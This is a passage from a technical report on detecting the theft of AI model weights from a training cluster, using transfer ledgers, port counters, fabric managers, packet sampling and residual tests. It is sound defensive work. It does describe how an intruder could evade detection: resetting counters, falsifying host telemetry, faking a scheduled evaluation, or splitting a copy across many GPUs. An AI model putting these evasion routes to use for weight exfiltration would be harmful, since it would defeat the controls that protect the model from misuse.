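These updates follow strict patterns. Licker and colleagues' software works out in advance which GPU will send which weights to which other GPU, and in what order. The defender could copy that schedule into the ledger. In the synchronous updates that *When Shards Fly* (2026) studies, training and answer-writing both stop until every machine has the new weights, so a full copy of the weights that moved while both were still running would not fit such a job. Timing is less informative in asynchronous systems, because their machines can collect new weights at different times.

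TensorHub is harder to predict because any machine with the current weights can pass them on, and a central server picks the least busy source when a request arrives. The defender can't list the sources beforehand but can count the copies. Suppose the reference model had 32 groups of answer-writing machines, each holding a full copy. An update should deliver 32 × 2 TB = 64 TB, so a total of 66 TB would mean one copy too many. Retries can also raise the total, so the ledger has to include them.

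TensorHub's server already keeps a list of which machines hold which version, which could almost serve as a ledger of authorised copies. But if the server fails, its replacement starts with an empty list and waits for the machines to report what they hold. A defender would therefore need a separate, permanent log of each transfer the server arranges.

Newer systems avoid sending the full weights. Jiang and colleagues measured six models during reinforcement learning and found that only 0.6 to 1.2 percent of the stored values changed per step, because most changes were too small to alter a value stored in 2 bytes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) sends only the changes, which makes updates 32 to 54 times smaller, or up to about 100 times smaller with compression. An update to the reference model would then be 20 to 63 GB instead of 2 TB.

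A full copy would stand out among updates that small, although a new machine still needs a full copy to start from. The updates also need protection, because someone with an old copy of the model could use them to bring it up to date.

### The transfer ledger

Each entry in the ledger should contain:

- the job, and the event that calls for the transfer;
- the source and the approved destination;
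- the expected size, format and time;
- the bytes that actually left the source and reached the destination.

The expected values come from the scheduler and the job's configuration. The measured values should come from network or storage equipment that the job does not control. The defender can also look for independent signs that the event happened.

| Transfer | Expected size in the reference job | Independent sign |
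|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint write | 14 TB | Complete set of new files in storage |
| Restart read | 14 TB, if a few GPUs read for all | Traffic between GPUs stops, then resumes |
| Evaluation read | 2 TB | Traffic of a forward pass on the evaluation machines |
| Conversion for serving | 2 TB read, 1 TB written | A new 1 TB model in storage |
| Load onto inference servers | 1 TB per copy | The servers start answering requests |
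| Full reinforcement-learning update | 2 TB per group of machines | Answer-writing pauses, or the machines switch version |

Two hypothetical hours show how the ledger works. In the first, the reference job saves two checkpoints and restarts once after a server failure. An evaluation loads the weights, and another job converts them for serving. In the second, the reference job saves two checkpoints and the scheduler lists one evaluation.

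| Entry | 10:00–11:00 | 11:00–12:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints | 28 TB written | 28 TB written |
| Converted model | 1 TB written | – |
| **Expected writes** | **29 TB** | **28 TB** |
| **Measured writes** | **29 TB** | **28 TB** |
| Restart | 14 TB read | – |
| Evaluation | 2 TB read | 2 TB read |
| Conversion | 2 TB read | – |
| **Expected reads** | **18 TB** | **2 TB** |
| **Measured reads** | **18 TB** | **4 TB** |
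| **Unexplained** | **0** | **2 TB read** |

The first hour balances even though it has far more traffic. In the second, 2 TB of reads match no entry. The evaluation may have crashed and loaded the weights again, in which case the scheduler should have a record of the second attempt, and the same machines should have received both copies. If the extra 2 TB went to a machine with no evaluation to run, the defender has a probable theft to investigate.

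The ledger should balance for each destination as well as for each hour. Otherwise, a restart that read 2 TB less than expected could offset a stolen 2 TB copy in the hourly total. Packet headers and resent data also keep real figures from matching exactly, so the defender needs a statistical rule for how large a gap to accept.

### Why reads matter as much as writes

In the second hour, every write was accounted for. A defender who watched only writes would have found nothing wrong, because copying a file leaves the original in place. An unauthorised write leaves an extra file that an inventory can reveal, but the only evidence of an unauthorised read may be a log entry or a byte count.

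Reads are also fast. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a US government computing center, reports a read speed of 600 GB per second in *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*. At that speed, reading 2 TB takes a little over three seconds. That speed was for many machines reading at once, and a single machine with a 400-gigabit connection would need at least 40 seconds for the same 2 TB. Commercial systems reach similar speeds. In a test described in StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0*, a commercial system loaded a checkpoint for a model with 1.25 trillion parameters in 29 seconds.

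Nobody could review a transfer in that time. A ledger checked hourly can reveal a theft from storage but cannot prevent it. To prevent one, the storage system would have to refuse any bulk read that did not already have an approved entry. This would be practical for scheduled evaluations and backups. Restarts after failures are harder because they can't be scheduled, but the defender could approve them in advance for machines already in the job.

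### Where the ledger fails

The ledger is only as reliable as the scheduler, because a thief who controlled the scheduler could invent an evaluation to create an entry matching the size of the stolen copy. The independent signs help here, because a machine that loads the weights but never produces the traffic of a forward pass is not running an evaluation. The list of approved destinations should also be outside the scheduler's control. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for two people to authorise critical operations involving protected models, and it would be sensible to apply that rule to adding a destination.

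If several jobs read checkpoints through the same storage account, the logs show that the account read 2 TB but not which job was responsible. Giving each job its own short-lived credentials solves this but makes jobs somewhat less reliable. Reflection had credentials expire in the middle of a run and crash the job, and operators may go back to shared accounts to avoid such failures.

Compression and incremental saves make expected checkpoint sizes unreliable. *BitSnap* (2025) shrinks checkpoints by storing some values less precisely and leaving others out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists incremental saves, which contain only what has changed, at 5 to 20 GB for a model whose full checkpoint is 840 GB. If the reference job switched to a 10 TB format and the ledger still allowed 14 TB, two 2 TB copies could fit within the 4 TB difference. The defender should therefore investigate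 transfers that are smaller than expected as well as larger ones.

Deduplication, in which a storage system keeps identical blocks of data only once, has a similar effect. A second copy of the weights may take up almost no extra disk space even though all 2 TB crossed the network. Some backup programs also don't send blocks that the destination already has, so a legitimate backup may transfer much less data than the checkpoint contains. The ledger needs separate figures for file size, bytes sent and disk space used.

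The compression that Brown and colleagues demonstrated is less of a problem at this point, because the thief's program must first read the weights at their stored size. For the reference job, that is 2 TB, or 1 TB if storage also holds a version converted for serving.

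## Measuring traffic with counters, fabric managers and mirrored flows

To use the table of expected traffic and the transfer ledger, a defender has to know what the network actually carried. Most clusters already have the equipment to measure this. Port counters measure the volume through each port, fabric managers record the layout of the network, and copies of passing packets show the sender and receiver of a transfer.

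### Port counters

A port counter is a running total that a switch or network card keeps for one of its ports. InfiniBand and Ethernet ports count the bytes and packets they send and receive, including RDMA traffic, along with errors and discarded packets. The defender finds the volume for a period by subtracting the reading at the start from the reading at the end.

InfiniBand's older data counters fill up too fast for this. Harnedy (2004), in *Definitions of Managed Objects for the InfiniBand Performance Management Agent (PMA)*, restates their definition from the InfiniBand specification. They record the number of bytes divided by four, so each count stands for a 4-byte word, and the total includes packet headers. A 32-bit counter can reach 4,294,967,295, which gives

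- 4,294,967,295 × 4 bytes ≈ 17.2 GB;
- 17.2 GB ÷ 50 GB per second (400 gigabits per second) ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A port in the reference job sends about 18.7 GB per step, so it would fill the counter before the step ends. The counter then stays at its maximum instead of restarting from zero, and later traffic goes uncounted until something resets it. Red Hat's *InfiniBand performance counter stops counting at 4.3 billion* describes this happening with Mellanox network cards on older versions of Red Hat's Linux system.

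The replacement is a 64-bit, or extended, counter. It still counts 4-byte words, but at 400 gigabits per second it would take about 47 years to fill. Rosenstock (2017), in *perfquery(8)*, the manual for a common tool for reading InfiniBand counters, notes that extended counters are optional and that the tool shows the basic ones by default. The defender should check that every device has extended counters. Under Harnedy's definitions, a device without a data counter should report zero, which looks the same as a port that sent nothing.

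Port counter readings are also easy to misinterpret by a factor of four. NVIDIA's *Supported Port Counters and Events* labels one counter as data "in bytes" but defines it as bytes divided by four. Sending a file of known size and checking the reading would show which unit a tool uses.

### How often to read them

A collector can poll the devices, asking each for its readings, or the devices can stream readings to the collector at fixed intervals. According to NVIDIA's *Telemetry*, the company's InfiniBand management software, UFM, reads about 30 counters per port every 30 seconds and a longer list of about 120 every five minutes. Ethernet switches can report more often, and the default interval in NVIDIA's *Open Telemetry Export* is one second.

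The reference job's steps last 20 seconds, so some 30-second readings would include one burst of gradients and others two. A port's readings would therefore swing between about 20 and 36 GB even in normal operation. Adding two consecutive readings solves this, because 60 seconds covers three steps and should total about 56 GB.

Long measurement intervals also make a theft harder to see. Suppose all 256 GPUs in one replica sent out their own parts of the weights, 7.8 GB each. That is 42 percent of what a port normally sends in one step, but less than 3 percent of what it sends in five minutes. UFM stores its history at five-minute intervals by default, so an investigator reviewing last week's traffic would have only the five-minute figures. Keeping more detailed history takes little storage. NVIDIA estimates that readings every 30 seconds from 1,000 machines with eight ports each take up about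 70 GB a month, which scales to about 144 GB for the reference job's 2,048 servers.

Reading counters at much shorter intervals produces a lot of data. NVIDIA's *High Frequency Telemetry* covers Ethernet switches that can read their counters every 100 microseconds, although the default is 5 milliseconds. At the shortest interval, one counter on one port produces about 90 MB in 10 seconds. One counter on each of the reference job's 16,384 ports would produce nearly 3 TB per step, more than the size of the weights. Each streaming session also lasts at most an hour. These readings are better suited to studying the shape of a burst, or one suspicious port, than to permanent monitoring.

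However often the counters are read, their totals don't include addresses. InMon, which makes network-monitoring software, says this is why counters can reveal a spike in traffic but not its cause. The port on a GPU's own network card at least identifies the sender, but a link between two switches mixes traffic from many GPUs, so a byte count there identifies neither the sender nor the receiver.

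### Fabric managers

A fabric manager is software that configures a fabric and collects information about its state. The name is confusing because NVIDIA sells a product called Fabric Manager that has little to do with managing an InfiniBand network.

The central program on an InfiniBand network is the subnet manager, which NVIDIA describes as the process that starts up the network, gives each port a local ID and manages the routes. InfiniBand packets carry these local IDs, so the defender needs the subnet manager's records to work out which machine sent a packet. The records should include past ID assignments, because an ID could belong to a different machine after the network changes. The defender can also use the routes to work out which switches a transfer should have crossed, and therefore which counters it should have raised.

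The subnet manager also sets up partitions, which NVIDIA describes as a way to isolate systems that share a fabric. Each packet carries a partition key, and a switch that enforces partitions drops packets with the wrong key. The ports count the dropped packets, together with a few that fail other checks. In a correctly configured cluster this count should barely change, so an increase may mean that a machine is trying to reach one outside its partition. Partitions cannot reveal misuse of a permitted connection.

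UFM, NVIDIA's fabric manager, collects port counters in one place. NVIDIA's *High-Frequency (Primary) Telemetry Fields* lists identifiers for the device and port, along with 64-bit totals of bytes and packets. These fields don't identify the machine at the other end of a transfer.

NVIDIA's Fabric Manager is a privileged program that works with NVSwitch chips, which connect GPUs over NVLink. It sets up routes between GPUs, manages partitions and monitors the links for errors (NVIDIA, 2019, since updated for newer servers). In the newer servers, an adapted InfiniBand subnet manager sets the switches' routing tables, and Fabric Manager handles the GPUs' side.

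| Data | InfiniBand subnet manager and UFM | Fabric Manager for NVSwitch |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | Machines, switches and links across the fabric | GPUs and NVSwitch chips in one server |
| Routing | Local IDs and routes between ports | Routes between GPUs |
| Partitions | Ports that may exchange data | GPUs that may exchange data over NVLink |
| Counters | Bytes, packets and errors for each port | Link errors; port counters come from separate tools |

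NVLink readings cover traffic that the network ports do not carry, including the 564 GB that each GPU in the reference job sends within its server at every step. They are probably a lower priority for detecting theft, because a thief would still have to move the copy out of the server. They matter more in systems that join a whole rack of GPUs by NVLink. For these systems, NVIDIA's *Telemetry Collection Configuration* gives a default collection interval of 60 seconds and covers GPUs, network cards and switches.

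Changes to NVLink partitions are a useful signal. According to NVIDIA, a GPU belongs to only one partition at a time, and changing partitions disrupts running work, so operators should do it during planned maintenance. A change during a training run, with no maintenance scheduled, needs an explanation.

Where the software runs affects how far the defender can trust it. On an ordinary server, Fabric Manager runs on the host, with full administrator rights by default, so an intruder who controls the host can also control Fabric Manager's reports. When several customers share a server, a separate trusted virtual machine can run it instead, and the customers' virtual machines cannot see the switches. In NVIDIA's GB200 racks, the equivalent programs run under the switches' operating system, separate from the training hosts.

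### Sampling packets

To see which machines are exchanging data, the defender needs information from the packets. Recording every packet would produce too much data, so switches usually sample packets at random. In sFlow, a widely used sampling standard, the switch copies the first 128 bytes of each sampled packet and adds the ports through which the packet entered and left. The copied bytes include the addresses of both machines, so a collector can group the samples into flows, which are sets of packets with the same sender and receiver.

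Phaal and Panchen, in *Packet Sampling Basics*, explain how to estimate a flow's size from its samples. If the switch samples one packet in 10,000, the collector multiplies the number of samples by 10,000. With 95 percent confidence, the error is at most about

196 percent ÷ √(number of samples from the flow).

For a 2 TB copy of the weights in 4,096-byte packets:

- 2 TB ÷ 4,096 bytes ≈ 488 million packets;
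- 488 million ÷ 10,000 ≈ 49,000 samples;
- 196 percent ÷ √49,000 ≈ 0.9 percent.

The defender would therefore see the copy and know its size to within about 18 GB. One in 10,000 is also a sparse sample; Cloudflare's *Recommended sampling rate* suggests rates as low as 1 in 4,000 for networks with a lot of traffic, which would bring the error below 0.6 percent.

The formula does not include the total traffic on the link, so gradient traffic can be thousands of times larger than a stolen copy without making the estimate of the copy's size less accurate, as long as the copy travels between a different pair of machines. Random selection also matters, because a switch that picked packets at regular intervals could synchronize with the repeating pattern of a training job.

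Smaller flows are harder to measure. A 7.8 GB piece of the weights from one GPU would produce about 190 samples, with an error of about 14 percent. But if the expected volume between two machines is zero, the defender needs only a single sample rather than an accurate size. A transfer of about 120 MB has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one.

Collecting samples over a longer period also reduces the error. In Phaal and Panchen's example of a phone call that sends one packet per second, an hour of sampling at 1 in 400 gives about nine samples and an error of 65 percent. A month gives about 6,700 samples and an error of 2.4 percent. But longer sampling delays the answer, and a presentation at SharkFest (2018), a conference on network analysis, lists slow attacks among the things sFlow is not useful for detecting.

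The amount of data is manageable. If the first switch on each path samples 1 packet in 10,000, the reference job would produce about 370,000 samples, or 48 MB of headers, per second. However, slides from the University of South Carolina describe how processing telemetry reports can overload a collector's processor, causing it to drop some reports. Lost samples make flows look smaller than they were. The defender can check for this by adding up the estimates for all flows through a port and comparing the sum with the port's byte counter.

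### Reading RDMA headers

Some ordinary monitoring tools built for internet traffic can also read the headers of RoCEv2, the usual way to run RDMA over Ethernet. One of them, sFlow-RT, can tell RDMA reads from RDMA writes, according to an online discussion (Gour and Phaal, 2018). sFlow-RT's *AI Metrics* applies the same approach to training clusters to measure traffic from all-reduces and other collective operations.

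One-sided reads may leave no record on the machine that held the data. Their packets still carry both machines' addresses, so a switch can provide the missing evidence.

Many networks store flow records, which summarise each flow in one entry instead of keeping its packets. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Export of RoCEv2 Base Transport Header (BTH) Information Using IP Flow Information*, point out that IPFIX, the standard format for these records, has no fields for the details of RoCEv2. They propose adding fields for the operation type, the partition key, the packet sequence number and, where the packet includes it, the connection's number at each end.

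Sequence numbers could be especially valuable because the defender could use them to count the packets between two samples from the same connection almost exactly, instead of estimating. The numbers start again after about 17 million packets, or 69 GB at 4,096 bytes each, but with 1 in 10,000 packets sampled, a busy connection would produce well over a thousand samples before each restart. Lin and Zhang warn that reading the extra fields may slow the device that exports the records, and suggest sampling or dedicated hardware to reduce the load.

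These tools are for Ethernet. On InfiniBand, the defender would probably rely more on port counters, although NVIDIA lists a UFM plugin that collects mirrored packets.

### Attributing a transfer

A bulk copy is visible in the samples, so the hard part is deciding whether it was legitimate. The defender first matches the addresses to machines, using the subnet manager's records or an inventory of network addresses. The defender then uses the scheduler's records to find the job each machine was running, and checks the ledger, which should contain a reason for the transfer.

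Some NVIDIA tools already bring much of this together. One set-up that NVIDIA uses to investigate slow training jobs combines readings from Ethernet switches, GPUs, network cards and hosts with job records from Slurm, a common scheduler. Using it to detect theft would mainly require adding the expected volumes and the ledger.

Attribution can still fail. If two jobs share a server, its address doesn't identify the job. The headers also don't identify the program or person behind a transfer. An evaluation machine that reads 2 TB from storage produces the same samples whether the evaluation is real or a thief is using the machine's access. Storage servers send data to so many machines for so many reasons that the source and destination addresses alone are rarely suspicious.

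Software on the hosts can provide some of the missing details. NVIDIA's *Real-Time Performance Monitoring and Faster Debugging with NCCL Inspector and Prometheus* describes a monitoring tool for NCCL, the company's library for collective operations, that labels each measurement with the job, the group of GPUs and the message size. A thief's program would have little reason to use NCCL, so its transfer would probably appear in the switches' byte counts but not in NCCL's. If a server's ports sent 30 GB more than its NCCL and storage traffic can account for, the defender knows which server to investigate and how much traffic is unexplained.

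### Mirror ports and full capture

A mirror port is a switch port that sends copies of passing packets to a monitoring system. The switch can copy each packet in full or only its beginning. Full copies let the defender examine everything about a transfer, including its contents.

A mirror port can't copy all the traffic on a busy switch. A switch with 64 ports at 400 gigabits per second can receive 25.6 terabits per second in total, and a 400-gigabit mirror port can carry only a sixty-fourth of that. It can't even copy all the traffic on one fully loaded link, which carries 400 gigabits per second in each direction.

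If about 50 ports in the reference job were copied to one mirror port, the switch would have to drop most of the copies during bursts. The mirror port could handle their average traffic, which is about 7.5 gigabits per second each. But the GPUs send their gradients at nearly the same time, so the copies would arrive much faster than the mirror port could send them on.

Truncating and sampling the packets reduce the volume enormously:

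| What the switch copies | Volume from a fully loaded 64-port switch |
|---|---|
| Whole packets | 25.6 terabits per second |
| First 128 bytes of each 4,096-byte packet | 800 gigabits per second |
| First 128 bytes of 1 packet in 10,000 | 80 megabits per second |

Another drawback of full capture inside the fabric is that a training job's traffic can contain the weights. The monitoring system would then hold its own copy of the model and need the same protection as the training machines. Truncated samples are much safer. Headers take up about half of each 128-byte sample, so the samples from a 2 TB copy would contain less than 4 MB of the weights, in scattered fragments.

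Full packet capture is practical at the boundary. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can carry at most 10.8 TB a day, which is less than one of the reference job's checkpoints. A month of recordings at full load would take 324 TB, about half of what the job writes in checkpoints every day. Investigators could then examine the complete packets even if an alert came weeks after the transfer.

### What encryption hides

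Thiergart and colleagues call for encryption on all links between accelerators in a weight enclave. They also want each accelerator to encrypt data before the host can reach it, so that a compromised host can't read it. Both measures make theft harder but also prevent monitoring equipment from reading the contents of the traffic.

The defender is left with metadata, such as the addresses, packet sizes, timing and volume of a transfer. If the encryption also covers the RDMA header, a switch can no longer distinguish a read from a write or see the sequence numbers. Any check that depends on these fields would have to run on the network card before the data is encrypted, or after the receiving card decrypts it.

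Byte counts and lists of permitted pairs of endpoints work equally well with encrypted traffic, once the defender has allowed for the few bytes that encryption adds to each packet. Encryption mainly makes alerts harder to investigate, because the captured packets would no longer show whether an unexplained 2 TB was a model or a dataset.

Encryption also requires two accelerators to share a key before they exchange data, so the system that issues keys could log each pair. Operators could check this log against the expected-traffic table. A key issued to two machines that aren't expected to communicate would be a warning before any data had moved.

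Encryption is a bigger problem at the boundary, where the contents matter most. A full recording of encrypted traffic is of little use if nobody can decrypt it. However, so little legitimate data leaves a training cluster that the operator can require it to pass through a gateway in a readable, approved format. The US government control that Thiergart and colleagues build on lists methods for preventing exfiltration, including strict adherence to protocol formats and comparing traffic with its expected volume and type.

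### Which readings to trust

An intruder on a host could falsify readings such as NCCL's measurements, the host's copy of the network card's counters, and Fabric Manager's reports when it runs on that host. Falsifying a switch's count would require a separate break-in, because a switch has its own operating system and administrators.

Switch readings still need protection. Rosenstock's manual says perfquery can reset the counters on a remote port as well as read them, so an intruder who could send reset commands might erase a total before anyone collected it. Frequent readings limit the damage, because a reset can hide only the traffic since the last reading. The collector should also raise an alert when a 64-bit total falls without a restart or planned reset, since a counter that large could never reach its limit in normal use.

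The telemetry system is another target. In NVIDIA's instructions for running UFM on several machines, the machines share readings over unencrypted web connections, so this traffic should stay on an isolated network. NVLink telemetry has settings that turn collection off or change the collection interval. The defender should log changes to these settings and treat missing readings as a possible attack until there is another explanation.

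A compromised fabric manager would be worse, because it could change routes and partitions as well as hide information. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the whole management network as Tier 0, the category for systems that could give an intruder control over everything else if compromised. It would make sense to send telemetry to a collector that fabric administrators can't alter, so that one stolen account couldn't change both the network and the evidence.

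The defender can compare each network card's byte count with that of the switch port at the other end of its cable, and can also compare the total bytes entering a switch with the total leaving it. The totals should match after allowing for packets the switch discards or duplicates and any gradients it adds together. An intruder would have to falsify counters consistently on several devices to hide a large transfer.

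These comparisons need accurate clocks. If a card and a switch take their readings a second apart, a whole 15.4 GB burst of gradients could appear in one reading but not the other. NVIDIA recommends the Precision Time Protocol for synchronising switches, because it keeps their timestamps accurate to within microseconds. Totals over several minutes are less sensitive to timing and can be used as a second check.

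### Where to measure

| Source | What it records | Usual frequency | Endpoints | Contents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port counters | Bytes, packets and errors | 1 to 60 seconds | Only the machine attached to the port | None | Cannot separate flows |
| InfiniBand subnet manager | Links, routes, local IDs and partitions | When the network changes | Pairs that may communicate | None | No record of actual transfers |
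| Fabric Manager for NVSwitch | GPU routes, partitions and link errors | When the state changes | GPUs that may communicate | None | Often runs on the host |
| Sampled headers | First 128 bytes of random packets | Continuous | Both machines | Small fragments, if unencrypted | Inaccurate for small flows |
| Full mirroring | Every packet | Continuous | Both machines | Everything, if unencrypted | Too much data inside the fabric |
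| Host software | Jobs, operations and message sizes | Varies | GPUs in each operation | None | An intruder on the host can falsify it |

For the reference job, a sensible arrangement would be:

- On the accelerator fabric, collect 64-bit byte counts from both ends of every server's cables at least every 30 seconds. If the fabric is Ethernet, also sample 1 packet in 10,000 where traffic enters the first switch, so that no packet enters the sample twice.
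- On the storage network, read the counters every second if the switches allow it, and sample about 1 packet in 1,000. There is less traffic here, and each large transfer has to match an entry in the ledger.
- On the fabric managers, save the topology, routes and partitions after every change, and send a copy to the separate collector.
- Inside the cluster, keep a few mirror ports free for short, truncated captures when a particular machine looks suspicious.
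- At the boundary, record every packet in full on every link that leaves the cluster, including those from the management network. A passive tap, which splits the signal in the cable itself, is safer than a mirror port because a compromised switch can't leave packets out of the copy.

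## Flagging transfers that do not fit the job

The defender now has a prediction of the job's traffic and measurements of what the network carried. The difference between them is the residual:

residual = measured traffic − predicted traffic.

A port in the middle of the reference job's pipeline should send about 57 GB per minute, including packet headers. If its counters show 65 GB, the residual is 8 GB. That is about the size of one GPU's share of the weights, but resent packets could also account for it. The defender needs a way to decide which residuals to investigate across thousands of ports at once.

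*FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a residual test for finding faulty links. Switches compare the number of bytes each port receives during an all-reduce with a predicted number, and raise an alert if the two differ by more than 1 percent. In simulations with 32 edge switches and 16 core switches, this threshold separated faulty links from healthy ones without error when the faulty link lost at least 1.5 percent of its packets. Smaller losses were harder to detect.

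Theft would be harder to detect this way. FlowPulse counts only packets tagged for one particular all-reduce, so it would miss a thief's packets. A theft detector has to count all traffic through the port, including background traffic, which makes the residual noisier.

The prediction also has to account for failed links. In the networks that Krebs and colleagues studied, switches spread each transfer over all available paths. If d bytes travel over s core switches and f of those have failed links, each remaining switch carries d/(s − f). Losing one of 16 switches raises the traffic through each of the others by 6.7 percent, which would trigger a false alarm at a 1 percent threshold.

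### Five tests

Volume is only one way in which a transfer can fail to fit the job. The five tests below run from strongest to weakest.

**Forbidden destination.** A machine that holds weights should never send data directly to certain addresses, such as those on the internet or the office network. A single packet to one of them breaks this rule, so the test needs no prediction and works for a transfer of any size. False alarms probably come mostly from misconfigured software, such as a program that looks for updates online.

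**Unexpected pair of endpoints.** A destination may be legitimate for some machines but not for this sender. The expected-traffic table lists the few permitted pairs. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a 512-GPU job on Alibaba's cloud in which each GPU had 64 possible destinations on its part of the network but exchanged data with only nine.

Even without the table, the defender can check whether machines exchange data only within their own job. The LLMPrism system of Jiang and colleagues puts any two GPUs that exchange data into the same group, so each group should match one job. A transfer to a machine outside the job would add that machine to the group or merge two jobs into one group, and the groups would no longer match the scheduler's list. This check would miss a transfer between two GPUs in the same job, which only the detailed table can reveal.

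Rerouting traffic around a failed link can also create unexpected pairs of endpoints. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes VCCL, a library used on clusters of up to 24,000 GPUs. VCCL prepares a backup connection for each GPU, usually through a second network card, and moves traffic there if a link fails. In one test, it did so after about 10 seconds of retries. The defender should list the backup pairs in advance and accept them only when the network switch has recorded a link failure.

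**Imbalance between bytes in and out.** In both the ring all-reduce and the pipeline, each GPU receives as much as it sends. A port in the reference job should therefore send and receive about 19 GB per step. Copying the weights out adds traffic in only one direction.

This test is especially useful for mixture-of-experts models, whose traffic is hard to predict. Li and colleagues found that the return trip of each all-to-all mirrors the outward one. A GPU that sends 50 MB and receives 30 MB on the way out should therefore send 30 MB and receive 50 MB on the way back, for a total of 80 MB in each direction. The totals balance over a whole step however the router distributes the tokens, if the job uses the same number of bytes per value both ways. Checkpoint traffic doesn't balance, so the defender has to count it separately.

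A transfer may not fit the job if its timing is unrelated to the training step. In the reference job, a port sends about 170 MB per second on average between bursts of gradients. If a port sends several gigabytes in one second in the middle of a step, that doesn't fit the job, but readings taken every 30 seconds would be too coarse to show it.

Liu and colleagues found that network cards in the same position in different replicas send bursts in nearly the same rhythm. The defender can therefore compare each port with its 63 counterparts without knowing exactly when a step should end. Timing is still weaker evidence than an unexpected pair, because a slow machine or a restart shifts the bursts.

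Resent packets, rerouted traffic and changes in expert routing can push a port's traffic above the predicted volume. Brown and colleagues also showed that a stolen copy can be smaller than the original. A smaller copy reduces the excess traffic but does not affect a test based on endpoints.

### One transfer at three places

Suppose an intruder moves a 2 TB copy of the weights to a spare server inside the cluster. The server has no job, but it may join one if another server fails, so it is not a forbidden destination.

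In the first case, the copy leaves through one GPU's network port and takes ten minutes, or 30 training steps. The port sends 67 GB per step on top of the predicted 19 GB, so its traffic is about 4.5 times the prediction. But over the same ten minutes, all the job's ports together send about 9,200 TB. The copy adds 0.02 percent to that total, while packet headers add about 1.6 percent. An alarm on total volume would have to allow for variations far larger than the copy.

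In the second case, the spare server reads the weights from a checkpoint, again in ten minutes. Checkpoint writes travel in the opposite direction, and the transfer ledger lists no reads for that period. The third case is a transfer from the cluster to an outside address over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, which takes about four and a half hours.

| Test | GPU's network port | Storage link | Boundary |
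|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden destination | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm at the first packet |
| Unexpected pair | Alarm: expected volume is zero | Alarm: the spare server has no job | Alarm: no approved transfer to this address |
| Bytes in and out | Alarm: 86 GB out per step, 19 GB in | Not usable: legitimate reads are one-way too | Alarm: far more goes out than usual |
| Timing | Alarm: traffic continues between bursts | Alarm: no restart or evaluation is under way | Alarm: hours of steady traffic |
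| Excess volume on this link | Alarm: about 4.5 times the prediction | Alarm: 2 TB instead of zero | Alarm: 2 TB instead of a few logs |
| Excess volume in the network's total | No alarm: 0.02 percent | Alarm, unless a restart hides it | Alarm |

If each of the 256 GPUs in a replica sent its own 7.8 GB of the weights over the same ten minutes, the excess at each port would be only 1.4 percent, but there would be 256 unexpected pairs instead of one. If the machine reading the checkpoint had a scheduled evaluation, the extra read would appear only in the ledger.

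### The false-alarm sum

These tests look decisive for a single transfer, but a defender has to run them continuously on every port. Suppose the cluster has 20,000 ports, including those of the reference job, and the defender tests each one every five minutes:

- 24 hours × 12 tests per hour = 288 tests per port per day;
- 20,000 ports × 288 = 5.76 million tests per day;
- 5.76 million × 1/10,000 = 576 false alarms per day.

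A test that is wrong once in 10,000 times can still create a lot of work. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, 576 alarms a day would take 96 hours, enough to occupy 12 people on eight-hour shifts. If there were one real theft a year, the staff would check about 210,000 false alarms to find it.

The defender could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. LLMPrism flags values more than three standard deviations above the average when it looks for performance problems. If residuals followed a bell curve, that rule would give about 7,800 false alarms a day at this scale. Four standard deviations would give about 180, and five would give fewer than two. Real traffic has more extreme values than a bell curve, so there would be more false alarms than these figures suggest. Each increase in the threshold also lets a larger theft go undetected.

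**Grouping ports by job** combines alarms that have a common cause. A restart interrupts traffic at all 16,384 of the reference job's ports. With a restart every three hours, as in Meta's Llama 3 run, a separate test for each port would raise about 131,000 alarms a day. Grouping reduces these to eight, one per restart, all of which can be explained from the scheduler's records.

The test should subtract the median residual of a port's counterparts in the other replicas from the port's own residual. A slow step or a new packet format affects all of these ports alike and cancels out, while a copy leaving through one port remains visible. Adding up the group's traffic instead would hide the copy again.

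Grouping alarms by job does little to reduce false alarms that occur independently on different ports. Suppose the 20,000 ports belonged to 20 jobs with 1,000 ports each. If each port has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, each job has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one. That makes about 550 job-level alarms a day, hardly fewer than without grouping.

Requiring two independent signs reduces these errors much more. If each sign is wrong once in 10,000 tests and the errors are unrelated, both are wrong once in 100 million, which is about one false alarm every 17 days. But if the second sign also appeared in a tenth of the cases where the first was wrong, there would still be 58 false alarms a day. Volume and timing from the same port counter are a poor choice because one fault can disturb both. A fault is less likely to affect both a switch's byte count and an unexpected address in the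 sampled packet headers.

VCCL's monitoring uses this approach to find slow network cards. It reports a problem only if the transfer speed falls below half its recent average for the same kind of operation and the amount of unsent data exceeds twice its previous maximum. The developers chose these thresholds from experience to avoid false alarms when operations overlap.

Requiring a second sign before raising an alert also means missing more thefts. If two independent tests each detect 90 percent of thefts, only 81 percent of thefts will trigger both. A forbidden destination should therefore trigger an alert on its own. An unexpected pair should also trigger one once the scheduler's records have ruled out a restart or a replacement server. The three weaker tests should trigger an alert only with support from another source.

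Experience with detecting network faults suggests that false alarms can be kept rare. Liu and colleagues' system sends test messages between machines and watches for delays and losses. It covered more than 40,000 network cards and found 4,816 failures in six months, and 98.2 percent of its reports were correct. That implies about 90 false reports, or one every two days. New jobs were a particular problem because machines that were still starting looked unreachable, so the system waited for each one to register before testing it.

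The high precision partly reflects how common network failures are. With the same 90 false reports and a single theft in six months, precision would be about 1 percent. A security team can still manage one false alarm every two days, but it would have to keep investigating carefully when almost every alarm was harmless.

### The two-node experiment

The most direct experiment on telling AI workloads apart by their network traffic used only four GPUs. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (July 2026), Sarbakysh and Moskvin studied whether an outside inspector could verify that a cluster was running finished models (inference) and not training new ones. They proposed limiting the traffic between servers, because training needs far more of it than inference.

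The researchers rented two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 GPUs. A single 100-gigabit Ethernet link joined the servers, without InfiniBand or GPUDirect RDMA. A program on each server recorded network counters every 15 seconds, and the graphs showed five-minute averages, each covering about 20 samples.

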